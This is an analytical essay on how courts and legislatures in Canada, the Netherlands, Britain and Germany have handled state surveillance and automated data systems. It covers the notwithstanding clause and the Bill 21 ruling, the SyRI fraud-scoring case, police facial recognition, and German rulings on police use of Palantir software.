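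Supervision of *Big Brother Watch*, the challenge to mass interception of communications by the intelligence services, ended within about four years of the final judgment in May 2021. The judges accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk, and the interception continued, but they faulted the British scheme for weak safeguards, such as the lack of independent approval for warrants. Parliament had already made much of the necessary reform before the ruling by replacing the old statute with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which requires a judicial commissioner to approve warrants. The reform also involved no mass deletion of files, and one legislature could make it for the whole country. These differences probably explain why supervision ended so much sooner than it did for a ruling about fingerprints.

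New Zealand has tried to make it harder for governments to leave declarations unanswered. Its courts can declare an Act inconsistent with the country's Bill of Rights, again without affecting the Act. Since a 2022 amendment, the Attorney-General has had to report a final declaration to Parliament, and the responsible minister then has six months to present the government's response. The government can respond that nothing will change, but it could not leave a declaration "under consideration" for four years without breaking the statutory deadline.

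### Canada's section 33

Section 33 of the Canadian Charter, the "notwithstanding clause", allows Parliament or a provincial legislature to declare in an Act that it will operate despite section 2 or sections 7 to 15. Section 2 protects freedom of religion, expression, peaceful assembly and association. Sections 7 to 15 protect, among other rights, liberty and personal security, freedom from unreasonable search, the rights of people under arrest or on trial, and equality. Nearly any Charter argument against an automated state system would rest on one of these sections. A privacy claim would usually rely on section 8, which covers searches, and a discrimination claim on section 15, which covers equality.

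Legislatures cannot use the clause to override the right to vote and to stand for the legislature, the right to enter Canada and move between provinces, or minority-language schooling rights. They also cannot use it to override the rest of the constitution, such as the division of powers between Ottawa and the provinces.

An override lapses after five years, though the legislature can re-enact it any number of times. If it does not, the law stays in force but claimants can challenge it under the Charter. A Canadian legislature can normally sit for no more than five years, so an election takes place before each renewal.

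Quebec, which had not agreed to the 1982 constitution, responded by adding the override to every provincial statute at once. The Supreme Court considered this in *Ford v. Quebec* (1988), the case about English shop signs that appears in the Canadian counts. It held that section 33 imposes only requirements of form. The legislature must expressly declare the override, but it can refer to the rights by section number, and judges won't ask whether it had a good reason. The court also held that an override cannot apply retroactively. A separate override still protected the sign rule from the Canadian Charter until February 1989, so the court struck the rule down under Quebec's own charter of rights, which that override did not cover. Within days Quebec passed a new sign law that overrode both charters. When the new override neared its end in 1993, the province relaxed the law instead of renewing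 the override.

Mach (2026), in *SCC’s Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses*, counts only a handful of uses between the late 1980s and 2018, and a marked increase since. The recent ones have mostly been *pre-emptive*, meaning that the legislature invoked the clause before any court had found a breach in the law:

- Quebec's Bill 21, passed in 2019, bars teachers, police officers and some other public employees from wearing religious symbols at work. The province has already renewed its override once.
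- Saskatchewan requires schools to get parents' consent before they use a pupil's preferred pronouns. The legislature passed the law with an override in 2023, weeks after a judge had suspended an earlier policy to the same effect.
- Alberta used the clause in October 2025 to end a teachers' strike, and later for laws on transgender people, including limits on medical treatment for the young. O Kelly (2026), in *Wither constitutional democracy*, counts four uses in all.

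Ontario also used the override clause in 2022 to ban a strike by education workers, then repealed the ban within weeks after other unions threatened to join in.

### The Bill 21 ruling

The Supreme Court of Canada ruled on Quebec's secularism law on 27 November 2026 in *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026). The staff summary lists six of the seven judges as accepting that the province had validly used the override clause, section 33. Chief Justice Wagner wrote that section 33 leaves the merits of using the clause to legislatures. An override therefore needs no pressing aim, no justification and, in words quoted in CBA National Magazine's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec's secularism law* (2026), no "prior judicial decision". This largely upholds *Ford*. The court did unanimously hold that the face-covering ban cannot apply to members of Quebec's legislature, because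 it breaches section 3, which the clause does not cover.

O Kelly objects that Canadian judges, who normally read the constitution as a "living tree" whose meaning grows, read only this clause literally. She adds that the constitution describes itself as the supreme law of Canada, with no exception for governments that set rights aside in advance. But the text of section 33 does not mention a prior ruling, so a court that required one would be adding a condition. In *Dark Magic, and Its Unmasking* (2026), a post on the Canadian public law blog Double Aspect, Leonid Sirota calls both the clause and Bill 21 ugly but welcomes the majority's refusal to read unwritten limits into section 33. He says the majority on that point was narrow, so some of the six judges who accepted Quebec's use of the clause seem to have been less sure that every use would be valid.

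Another objection relies on section 28, which guarantees Charter rights equally to men and women "notwithstanding anything in this Charter". Bill 21 falls hardest on Muslim women who cover their hair. By four to three, the court held that section 28 only guides the interpretation of other rights and cannot block an override. Macfarlane (2026), in *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong*, thinks this is plainly mistaken. An early draft made section 28 subject to the override, and the framers removed those words after women's organisations lobbied against them. Wagner knew that history but saw no sign that the campaigners wanted to rank sex discrimination above other kinds, and thought a hierarchy of rights would make the Charter incoherent. Macfarlane answers that section 33 already creates one by allowing overrides of only some rights. His argument is stronger, but Canadian courts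 must now follow the ruling. That may hurt Alberta's teachers, whose union argues, as Koshan describes, that the strike law burdens women unequally because about three quarters of the province's teachers are women.

The court also ruled, four to three, that judges may declare that a law breaches the Charter while an override keeps it in force. Justice Karakatsanis wrote that a declaration can "promote democratic accountability" by making clear to citizens which rights their representatives have set aside. On this view, the five-year limit relies on voters to judge the override, and they can do that better if a court has examined the evidence. Opponents usually argue that the clause takes the question away from judges, so giving an opinion that changes nobody's legal position draws them into politics. Sirota supports the power but expects its practical effect to be small. Lawyers in the case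 were more hopeful. One of them, Shalini Konanur, told Mach that it gives public interest groups a reason to sue even where an override is valid.

The Canadian declaration may not last, however. The court made no declaration in the Quebec case, because only three judges wanted one. Justice Martin, the fourth judge to support the power to make declarations, would have struck the law down under section 28 and so saw no need for one. Hartery's *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding* (2026) argues that the four votes may not form a binding holding, because only Justice Kasirer both upheld the override and had to decide whether to declare a breach.

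The court will return to the question in March 2027, in Saskatchewan's appeal over its pronoun law. The province's Court of Appeal held that a pre-emptive override does not prevent courts from declaring a rights breach, according to Langlois' *UR Pride case* (2026). Nine judges will sit, and three of them will be new to the issue after Martin's retirement on 30 November 2026. If two of those three side with Wagner, Canadian judges will lose the power to make such declarations, which they had apparently just gained.

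### A police scoring system behind an override

No well-documented override has protected an automated state system. The recent ones cover religious dress, language, strikes, election spending, pronouns and medical care. Quebec's blanket override of 1982 nominally covered every statute its agencies then relied on, including any that involved computer files, and some later overrides drew so little notice that an example may have been forgotten. Provinces may not have needed an override for these systems. In the Canadian search cases, legislatures could usually recover a police power by adding a warrant requirement or a duty to notify, which is politically easier than announcing that a law sets aside the protection against unreasonable search.

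A province could attach section 33 to an Act that authorises its police to score residents on how likely they are to commit violence, using arrest records, ambulance calls and social work files.

The override has to be in an Act, not in a police policy. A force that already runs the software under its general powers therefore has no protection until the legislature passes a statute, and under *Ford* that statute can't cover earlier scoring. A precise Act would probably cure a legality defect even without the override. The override adds protection against a proportionality ruling, the kind that would force the province to drop the social work files or stop scoring people who have never been arrested.

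If a man with a high score, whom officers visit every month, argued in court that the scoring is an unreasonable search and discriminates by race, the judge could not strike the Act down on either ground. On the view of the four judges in the Quebec case, the judge could hear evidence about the software and declare that it breaches both rights, but the police could keep visiting him. If the software were biased against women instead, section 28 would not help them.

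He can still argue that the police broke the Act itself, and a ruling from earlier in 2026 protects that route. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Democracy Watch v. Canada (Attorney General)*, a campaign group wanted judges to review the federal ethics commissioner's finding that cleared former prime minister Justin Trudeau over funding decisions involving a charity. An Act of Parliament barred courts from reviewing the commissioner's conclusions on law or fact. All nine judges held that bar unconstitutional. The constitution guarantees that courts can check whether public authorities have acted within the law, and debate in Parliament is no substitute, since politicians cannot rule on whether a decision was lawful. This guarantee does not come from section 2 or sections 7 to 15, so an override should not be able to remove it.

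If the Act lists three kinds of record and the police add a fourth, such as phone location data bought from a broker, a judge can stop them, and the province cannot bar the challenge from court. The strength of this protection depends on the drafting, because an Act that lets police use "any information the chief considers relevant" gives the judge very little to enforce. The override reduces judicial control and *Democracy Watch* preserves some of it, but a determined legislature can reduce that protection to a formality by granting wide powers.

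He could also argue that the province is making criminal law, which only the federal Parliament can do. The province would answer that this is policing, and provinces do run police forces. Rights that the clause cannot override would still apply in full if, for example, the province used the scores to take people off the electoral roll. He has no equivalent of the European Court of Human Rights. The UN Human Rights Committee can hear complaints against Canada, but its views do not bind Canadian courts.

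After five years the province has to renew the override or face the Charter claims. Wells (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s dissenters on the law’s “terrible dilemma”*, takes some comfort from this in the case of Bill 21, because Quebecers are still arguing about the law and it may not last another decade. But as Sirota points out, Quebec's voters have already re-elected the government that passed it, so voters are an uncertain check even on a famous law. They would be a weaker check on a scoring system. Ontario's education workers knew what the 2022 law did to them and had unions to fight it, whereas most people on a police list don't know they are on it. For them, a lawsuit that can end only in a declaration might be worth bringing for the evidence alone, because the police would have to explain in open court, as far as secrecy rules allow, how the software selects people.

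## Rulings that a clear law was missing: Dutch fraud scoring and British facial recognition

A government that loses in court because its rules are vague or secret seldom needs an override clause, since it can write better rules and keep the software. The Netherlands and Britain both lost cases roughly like this in 2020. The Dutch government gave up its fraud-scoring system, and Parliament later passed a separate data-sharing law that critics call the system's successor. British police kept their facial recognition cameras, rewrote their policies, and won when claimants sued again in 2026.

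### How SyRI picked people to investigate

Dutch agencies were comparing files long before SyRI had a statute. In a project that began in 2005, they used water consumption figures from 65 municipalities to check the living situation of people on social assistance. After the data protection authority criticised the project, investigators moved the matching into a closed environment known as the "black box", where they also built risk profiles. According to The Hague District Court, SyRI had no explicit basis in an Act until 1 January 2014. So when the judges examined SyRI, it already had the kind of statute that usually follows a lost case.

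A SyRI project worked like this:

1. Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, asked the social affairs minister to run a project. They named the data and the risk model they wanted to use.
2. A foundation that handles data for municipalities linked the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes.
3. Software checked the coded records against a set of indicators. Each indicator carried points, with more points for less likely circumstances, and anyone who reached a cut-off became a potential hit.
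4. The foundation restored the identities behind the hits, and analysts at the labour inspectorate decided which ones deserved investigation.
5. The minister sent "risk reports" on those people to the bodies that had asked for the project, and to police or prosecutors on request.

The law let SyRI use 17 categories of data, including tax, debts, pensions, education and health insurance. The government gave a few examples of suspicious patterns, such as a person who rents several lock-up garages and registers several vehicles in a short time, but it kept the actual indicators secret. Nobody had to tell residents that SyRI had processed their records, and a person with a risk report could learn of it only by asking. Officials had started five projects under the new law by the time of the hearing and had used SyRI only in what they called problem districts.

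### What the Dutch judges objected to

Several civil society groups sued, and a trade union federation joined them. Dutch judges cannot test an Act against the Dutch constitution, but they can refuse to apply one that conflicts with a treaty. On 5 February 2020 the court held that the SyRI provisions breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights and had no binding effect.

The judges ruled that the statute had too few safeguards to show that the intrusion was necessary and proportionate. They expressly left open whether the statute was clear enough to count as a legal basis. This was formally a proportionality ruling, but most of the defects were omissions from the legislation, and Parliament could have added much of what was missing while keeping the scoring.

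The judges agreed with the government that fraud was a serious problem and that linking files was an acceptable way to look for it. They found no sign that SyRI used self-learning software, though they noted that the law would have allowed it. Their main objection was that outsiders could not check the system. The government described the model as a simple decision tree built on validated indicators, but the legislation revealed neither the indicators nor how they had been validated. The judges therefore could not verify this description or rule out that the scoring treated a low income or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud.

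The judges also objected to the breadth of the data, since it was hard to think of any personal data that SyRI could not process. Each agency judged for itself whether its files were necessary, and no independent body reviewed a project as a whole before it began. A steering group advised the minister, but its members came from agencies with an interest in catching fraud, and the minister could ignore the advice.

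The court declared that the SyRI provisions did not bind the successful claimants or the people they represented, and it dismissed the other claims. It refused to make the state disclose its risk models or destroy the data. It also upheld section 64 of the same Act, which lets much the same agencies share data to fight the same kinds of fraud. Some accounts suggest a broader order, including ESCR-Net's case summary, *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor de Mensenrechten et al. v. The Netherlands*, which describes an order to stop using SyRI.

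The government announced in April 2020 that it would not appeal, and it withdrew SyRI. But in December 2022 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and its Dutch partners reported that officials had kept using a slightly adapted version in poor neighbourhoods. If so, some of the work continued after the legal instrument ended, and officials could argue that section 64 still allowed them to compare the files.

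### The partnerships Act, or "Super SyRI"

The government was already working on the Data Processing by Partnerships Act before the judgment. It had consulted on a draft in 2018, and it sent the bill to Parliament in April 2020, less than three months after the ruling. The House of Representatives passed the bill that December. The same month, a parliamentary inquiry reported on the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters.

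The Senate took another three and a half years to decide. It asked for opinions from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Council of State and the Data Protection Authority, which advised it to reject the bill. The Senate approved the bill in June 2024, and the Act took effect on 1 March 2025, according to the Dutch government's *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024). A decree published in the meantime fills in many of the details.

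The Act covers four partnerships that already existed. One tries to protect the integrity of the financial sector, and another traces criminal or unexplained wealth. Regional centres combat organised crime, and "care and safety houses" deal with cases, such as domestic violence, that involve both social care and criminal justice. The table compares SyRI with the Act, which was published as *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024) in the Staatsblad, the official gazette.

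| | SyRI | Partnerships Act |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Finding fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes, and breaches of labour law | Organised crime, illicit wealth, financial integrity, complex care and safety cases |
| Police and prosecutors | Could receive risk reports on request | Members of partnerships, supplying and receiving data |
| Private partners | None among the designated bodies | Allowed if a partnership cannot reasonably reach its aim without them |
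| Data | 17 categories, covering nearly everything | Separate lists for each partnership, including police records; a decree can extend some lists |
| Transparency | Secret indicators and model | Public explanation of the indicators or other logic; no algorithms whose results people cannot trace and check |
| Oversight | Non-binding advice from the agencies' own steering group | Legality advisory committee, periodic privacy audits, published annual report |
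| Maximum storage | Generally two years | Generally five years |

Critics, including groups that had won the SyRI case, nicknamed the bill "Super SyRI". They have a good argument about scale, since the regional centres alone bring together the police, the tax authority, the employee insurance agency, the immigration service, the labour inspectorate and the municipalities, which include most of the bodies that supplied SyRI's data. Members must share the listed data unless they see weighty reasons not to, in many cases despite ordinary secrecy rules. A private partner, such as a bank, can receive results that serve its own legitimate interests if those interests fit the partnership's purpose. However, private partners can't receive the tax authority's data, and the staff they send may not also do commercial work for them.

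The wealth-tracing partnership comes closest to SyRI in its methods. It may apply preset indicators to coded records to report on a regional trend, then use that report to produce others on the finances or business contacts of particular people. Its members include the tax authority as administrator of income-dependent allowances, the field in which the childcare scandal occurred. A decree can allow the financial partnership and the regional centres to use automated analysis. Adding a private partner to either is harder, because the government must show both Houses a draft, and a fifth of the members of either House can insist on a full Act.

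The Dutch government instead presents the law as a set of strict conditions for partnerships that had been working under unclear rules. Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, then the responsible minister, argued that the confusion sometimes stopped agencies from acting when they needed to, and that clearer rules would also protect personal data better. Members of the public get a contact point for exercising their data protection rights. The minister also promised the Senate a test of how the main safeguards were working after one year, in addition to the usual review after five.

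Both descriptions are partly right. The Act doesn't revive SyRI, since it has other purposes and leaves routine checks on benefit claimants to other laws. It also addresses the worst of the secrecy by requiring partnerships that use automated analysis to explain its logic in public. A person must also check how a result came about before anyone receives it. These rules match the court's complaints closely enough to suggest that the judgment influenced the text, although the bill's main purpose came first.

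The Act does less to meet the court's demand for independent oversight. The partners set up the legality committee, which assesses new processing and makes proposals, so it could turn out much like the steering group that failed to satisfy the judges. The Act leaves the rules on the committee's membership to a decree. The audits are a firmer safeguard, because the Data Protection Authority receives the results and a partnership that fails must undergo another check within a year. But they take place after the processing has begun, whereas the court wanted an independent review beforehand. No court appears to have reviewed the Act on these points.

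### Bridges and the missing policy

No Act of Parliament deals specifically with police use of live facial recognition. South Wales Police used it about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, relying on general police powers, data protection law, a government code on surveillance cameras and its own documents. The High Court found this sufficient in 2019 and rejected Edward Bridges's claim. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal reversed that decision on three points, summarised in *The Queen (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020).

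One ground was the lack of a sufficiently clear legal framework. The Court of Appeal's full judgment, *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), shows that the documents settled little. One let police put on the watchlist anyone "where intelligence is required", which in effect meant anyone who interested them, while another left that category out. The cap of 2,000 images came from the software contract. On location, the force could only point to a statement that it had used the cameras at all kinds of events, which set no limit on future use.

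The other two points were that the force had not checked for bias and that its data protection assessment was inadequate, because the force had assumed that the cameras did not infringe Article 8.

The judges held that a force's own policy can count as "law" under Article 8 if the force publishes it and it sets real limits on officers' discretion, so they did not ask for a statute. They said it was not for them to decide whether the rules belonged in a national code or in local policies, though they thought it might be prudent to make the local policies consistent. Ball (2026), in *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute*, says the ruling disappointed campaigners who had wanted legislation. It made compliance easy for the police, since a chief constable can change a policy without a vote in Parliament. South Wales Police did not appeal.

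Police forces tightened their policies afterwards, and the College of Policing, which sets professional standards, issued national guidance. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. In 2023 it reported no statistically significant difference in accuracy by race or sex at the settings the forces used, but at lower match thresholds the software wrongly flagged black people more often.

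Police use of facial recognition then grew well beyond the Welsh trial. The Metropolitan Police, which covers most of London, counted about 200 deployments and more than three million scanned faces in the year to September 2025, roughly six times the estimate for the whole Welsh trial. The force also tested fixed cameras in Croydon from October 2025 to March 2026, which led to 173 arrests, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The same announcement mentions £11 million to triple the number of camera vans in England and Wales, and reports that crime in the Croydon area fell 10.5% from the previous year, which the cameras may or may not have caused.

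### The second British case

In February 2024 a camera near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer youth worker, to a watchlist photograph of his brother. Officers questioned him and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the policy the Metropolitan Police adopted in September 2024, so the court reviewed rules written after his stop.

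The High Court rejected the claim on 21 April 2026. *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) describes a policy that lets police use the cameras only at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect major events and important sites, or where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be at a particular place. The policy also sets out who may go on a watchlist and requires senior officers to weigh the effect on rights, including the right to protest, before each deployment. The judges found these limits materially different from the loose documents in the Welsh case.

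The claimants argued that the hotspot rule let police put cameras across large parts of London, because officers could identify hotspots from "operational experience". The judges took the phrase to mean the force's collective knowledge, used alongside crime data, and called this "a far cry from the 'hunch'" of one officer. They refused to admit expert reports on how much of London the policy could cover and whether the cameras work, because they considered neither issue relevant to whether the policy was lawful.

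Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, stresses how much Thompson and Carlo's narrow claim left unanswered. They did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that the force had breached its equality duty. Bridges had lost on proportionality, but that ruling covered only two deployments and their effect on him. The Court of Appeal accepted that a challenge to a general policy might require judges to weigh the effect on everyone affected. No court has decided whether scanning millions of people a year is proportionate.

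Bernard Keenan, a law lecturer at University College London, told Ball that the 2026 judgment was defensible as public law but frustrating, because campaigners had nowhere else to raise their wider concerns. He thought the Court of Appeal might have to return to the subject. Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, on the day of the ruling, that an appeal would follow.

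### A statute for a technology already in use

Six years after Bridges, the government has decided to legislate. In its *Options assessment* (2025), the Home Office interprets Bridges as confirming that police have a legal basis for facial recognition, which is a generous reading because the police lost the case. It still wants a new law, mainly because the patchwork of rules does not give forces enough confidence to use the technology "at significantly greater scale", or the public enough confidence that forces will use it responsibly. A clear statute would therefore protect people who walk past the cameras and also make it easier to install more of them.

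The consultation ran from December 2025 to February 2026. The government replied on 4 November in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), saying it intended to legislate for police and other public bodies and to set up an independent oversight body that can enforce standards. According to the accompanying announcement, this body could ask a court for an injunction against a force that breaks the rules, and forces would have to use technology that independent testers had checked for bias.

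The proposed law would also allow facial recognition only when officers believe that wanted people "could be present in an area". This adapts a suggestion in Bridges, where the judges' example of a proper limit was a rule requiring police to have reasonable grounds to think that people on the watchlist *will* be there. Some wanted person could nearly always be present on a busy London street, so the new test might stop very few deployments. If Parliament adopted the stricter version, police might have to give up some of the hotspot deployments that the High Court accepted.

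By mid-November, the government had still not laid before Parliament its Police Reform Bill to settle this. William Webster, who holds the existing watchdog post of Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) of 17 November. But he wanted to know which safeguards would be in the Act and which in a code of practice, how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the new body would have enough money. He had also seen forces operate the cameras differently, which the Court of Appeal's remark about consistency was meant to prevent.

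The government that took office in the summer of 2026 has kept the reform plans. Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood told MPs in September that the case for police reform was unchanged (Home Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). In late November the Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology (*New inquiry*, 2026), so MPs may question the plans before they have a bill to amend.

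### What the two rulings changed

Without the Dutch ruling, the minister could have kept sending out SyRI risk reports under a valid statute, and had been developing new risk models for companies and addresses. The ruling took that power away, and no later law has openly restored it. The partnerships Act would probably have passed anyway, perhaps with weaker duties to explain the software. Agencies can still share files about a neighbourhood, so how much residents gained depends heavily on whether officials have stopped scoring them, which the 2022 reporting puts in doubt.

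Without Bridges, the High Court's 2019 decision would have stood, and forces would have had little legal reason to publish watchlist criteria or limit where they put the cameras. They could also have put off bias testing more easily. The ruling led to tighter rules, but it didn't slow the spread of the cameras for long, and police lawyers learned from it which gaps to fill before the next case. The tighter rules wouldn't have done much for Thompson, because they govern whom police may look for and where, and his brother, who was wanted for a serious assault, would have belonged on almost any watchlist.

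## German police data analysis: conditions set by the court and the laws passed after it

On 16 February 2023, the German Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the police data laws of Hesse and Hamburg. It set out which combinations of data, software and suspicion a legislature may allow. This showed states that wanted the software how to authorise it lawfully. The ruling went much further than that of the British judges, who told police to write clearer rules but left most of the content to them. Several German states have since passed or revised police data laws, and the federal government has drafted its own. Two of the new laws are already before the same court.

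### What the software does

Hesse's platform, hessenDATA, is a version of Gotham, made by the American company Palantir. The state bought it in 2017 and passed a statute for it a year later. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's full judgment, *Automated data analysis* (2023), the platform automatically took in three police databases: law enforcement records, data stored for future investigations and a log of every case police handle. Officers also used phone traffic data, the contents of seized phones and internal police messages. An officer who enters a phone number might learn that its owner once reported a stolen bicycle, was in a car crash with a suspect and appears in the contacts of a phone seized in another town.

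Hesse argued that warnings went unnoticed because police kept their records in separate systems. It cited the murders by the NSU, a neo-Nazi group that killed people across Germany for years before police realised who was responsible.

The case log worried the judges most, because it holds witnesses, people who report crimes and people involved in traffic accidents. Hesse's interior ministry told them that nobody in it was "uninvolved" in the police sense. Phone mast data add many more people unconnected to a crime, since one request for the phones near a mast returns about 100,000 records. Some 2,099 people had access to hessenDATA and used it in about 14,000 cases a year. The ruling covered only its use to prevent crimes rather than avert a particular danger, which accounted for 12,000 of these cases.

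### The sliding scale

The judges treated the analysis of stored data as an intrusion of its own, separate from collecting the data, because software can produce knowledge about a person that no single file contains. The intrusion grows with the amount and sensitivity of the data, the number of uninvolved people in it and the power of the analysis. It also grows when nobody can easily check how the program reached a result. The conditions for using the software then depend on how serious the intrusion is:

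- **Serious:** police need an identifiable danger, and it must threaten a particularly weighty interest, such as life, liberty, the security of the state or vital infrastructure.
- **Less serious:** one of those two conditions is enough. If there is an identifiable danger, police may also act against crimes of merely "considerable" weight.
- **Slight:** police need only respect the limits on the purposes for which they hold the data. This covers software that finds nothing officers could not have found by hand, only more slowly, and software that only maps dangerous places.

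Suppose burglars in a small town keep using the same van. An officer enters its number plate, and the program lists matches from the force's own theft and traffic files. If the statute names those files and allows the program only to show matches, police can run the search even when no life is in danger, and probably even when there is no identifiable danger, but they still need some reason to search.

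The same force might instead load its whole case log, two years of phone mast data and the contents of every seized phone, then have the program look for unusual patterns and rank residents by how dangerous they seem. This search starts without a suspect and may pick out a woman who happened to witness two fights. Police may run it only if specific facts point to a certain kind of incident within a foreseeable time, and to people they can identify well enough to target. A credible tip that two brothers are collecting explosives to attack a stadium would probably meet this test. Knowing that burglaries rise every winter would not, because general experience is not enough and protecting household goods is not important enough to justify the search.

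The court held that if a legislature wants police to act earlier, it must write the limits into the Act itself. The Act must specify the databases, explicitly rule out self-learning systems and set basic limits on the methods. Police may settle the technical details if the Act requires them to publish their decisions. Restraint in practice cannot replace limits in the Act, and neither can the name given to the power. Hamburg had called its power data "interpretation" instead of "analysis" to keep out intelligent algorithms, but the judges saw no significant difference between the words.

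The court left open the large question of whether a state law that accepts the strictest threshold must also limit the data and methods.

### A void law and a working system

The court struck down Hamburg's power, but police there had not used it, so the ruling stopped no searches there. Hesse's police could keep searching to prevent crimes for up to seven and a half months, under interim conditions set by the court. Officers needed specific facts suggesting that someone had already committed a particularly serious offence, and they had to expect similar offences that would endanger life, limb or the security of the state. Each time, they had to explain in writing why the conditions were met and why the data would help. They could not use information from bugged homes, hacked computers, phone taps, informants or similarly intrusive sources.

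The judges adapted these terms from Hesse's account of its own practice, in which officers start from an offence and ask whether more will follow. The judges doubted that the practice was as careful as it sounded, because the ministry had said that officers routinely treated all the data on the platform as suitable and, for some types of crime, assumed in every case that more offences would follow.

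The grace period is understandable, but it means a state that has already built its system when it loses in court faces a softer remedy than a state that has only passed a law.

### Hesse's second law

Hesse amended its provision on police data analysis in 2023, as the court had required. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a civil rights organisation that had backed the earlier complaints, backed another in June 2024. In *Verfassungsbeschwerde*, Singelnstein (2024) challenges each of the three grounds on which the new law permits analysis.

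GFF's *Hesse pushes the boundaries of big data analysis* sets out the main objections to the state's new law. The analysis still includes the case log and can include large amounts of phone mast data, and the law expressly covers evidence such as seized phones and laptops. Police can use the software well before there is a danger. They also write many of the rules themselves, and no data protection officer has to check the searches regularly.

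These objections are not equally strong under the 2023 test. The judges told legislatures to specify which data police may use, so naming seized phones in the Act partly complies with the ruling, even though including them keeps the intrusion serious. The judges also allowed legislatures to leave technical rules to the police, so GFF goes too far if it means that any such delegation is unlawful. The delegation objection depends on whether the Act itself fixes the databases and basic methods and requires police to publish the rest. The outcome of the oversight objection is harder to predict, because the judges accepted random checks and did not settle the details.

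The objection about timing is the most serious. If the law lets police search nearly all their files, covering everyone in them, before there is an identifiable danger, it repeats the defect the judges found in the old law. Hesse's best answer would be that its limits on data and methods now reduce the intrusion enough to justify a lower threshold. In the first case, it told the judges that only trained officers had access, that their access rights depended on their role, and that they checked the legal conditions before every search. The legislature also denies that hessenDATA is for predicting crimes.

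The second case has been moving slowly. In March 2026, Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx gave the court the views of Germany's best-known hacker association in *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*. They criticised the law's vague wording and its openness to different methods, and discussed whether anyone can audit the software.

### Bavaria's three powers

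Bavaria's police used VeRA, their version of Gotham, for at least a year without a legal basis, according to GFF's *Black box Palantir*. The state passed a law only after data protection officials objected. The law, Article 61a of the police act, took effect on 1 August 2024. It provided a legal basis but left open whether the searches were proportionate. Eight people, including a defence lawyer, activists and football supporters, took that question to the court in July 2025, just inside the one-year limit for challenging a new Act. Because the searches are secret, complainants need to show only that police are reasonably likely to have used their data.

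The article contains three separate powers, which Moini (2025), in *Verfassungsbeschwerde*, the complainants' lawyer, attacks one by one.

| Power | When police may search | Data | Moini's main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | At least an "impending danger" to listed important interests | Police databases of any kind, plus material officers add by hand | Threshold too low for almost unlimited data |
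| Repeat offences | Facts suggest more particularly serious offences of the same kind within a foreseeable time | Listed databases; nothing from bugged homes or hacked computers; no audio or video | Some listed offences protect only property |
| Wider interests | A danger or impending danger to a longer list of interests | Same as for repeat offences | Covers ordinary crimes against property |

Bavaria's law takes the judgment into account. All three powers rule out self-learning systems, automated decisions that seriously harm someone, and direct automated matching against the open internet. Only trained staff may use the software, it may display only results that match the search terms, and officers must log what they do. The power over repeat offences closely resembles the terms the judges wrote for Hesse.

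Even so, the general power looks vulnerable. The judges define an identifiable danger partly by what police know about the people involved. Moini argues that Bavaria's "impending danger" lets police act on signs that somebody is preparing a crime, without knowing who. He also argues that the court could not save the clause by reading the missing condition into it, and that a state constitutional court's decision has not already fixed it. If he is right, the power is unconstitutional, because it places almost no limit on the data.

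Bavaria's power over repeat offences resembles Hesse's formula but leaves out the requirement that the expected offences endanger life, limb or state security. Officers need only expect more offences from a list, some of which concern property. Because this power does not require an identifiable danger, under the court's 2023 scale it must serve a particularly weighty interest unless the intrusion is slight.

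The power that covers the longest list of interests may, surprisingly, have the best chance in court. If the limits on data and methods make the intrusion less serious, the judges accept an identifiable danger together with crimes of considerable weight as sufficient grounds. But in Bavaria too, all three powers draw on the case log, so the searches include victims and witnesses. Moini also doubts that the ban on self-learning systems is clear enough, and expects Gotham's AI functions to produce results nobody can retrace. In 2023 the judges assessed the laws by what they permitted, so a clearly worded ban should count in Bavaria's favour whatever Gotham can do.

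### North Rhine-Westphalia changes its law first

North Rhine-Westphalia had a Gotham platform and a statute before the judgment. In October 2022, GFF challenged the state's power to merge, match and analyse police data (GFF, 2022). According to GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis*, the state amended the law extensively in late 2025, and the court declined to hear the complaint in February 2026. Police there may still use Gotham.

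The order of events suggests that the amendments had made the complaint out of date. The court's refusal to hear the case did not settle whether the old or the new law is valid. Opponents have to bring a new challenge to the amended law within a year of the date it took effect. The complaint may have helped to bring about tighter rules, as some Canadian cases did before any final judgment, but no court has ruled on whether the new rules are tight enough.

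### The judgment as a reason to legislate

*Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026) reports that Hamburg also revised its rules and describes a wave of similar bills across Germany. Bäuerle counts almost three dozen earlier rulings on the security agencies' information powers and sees the same pattern in the data analysis ruling, in which the court left the instrument in place but demanded improvements.

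Baden-Württemberg consulted on a bill in 2025. According to the campaign group IMI, most experts at a hearing that autumn supported it, including the state's police chief. Opponents demonstrated in Stuttgart. The state amended its police act that November. Saxony-Anhalt also had a draft bill in 2025.

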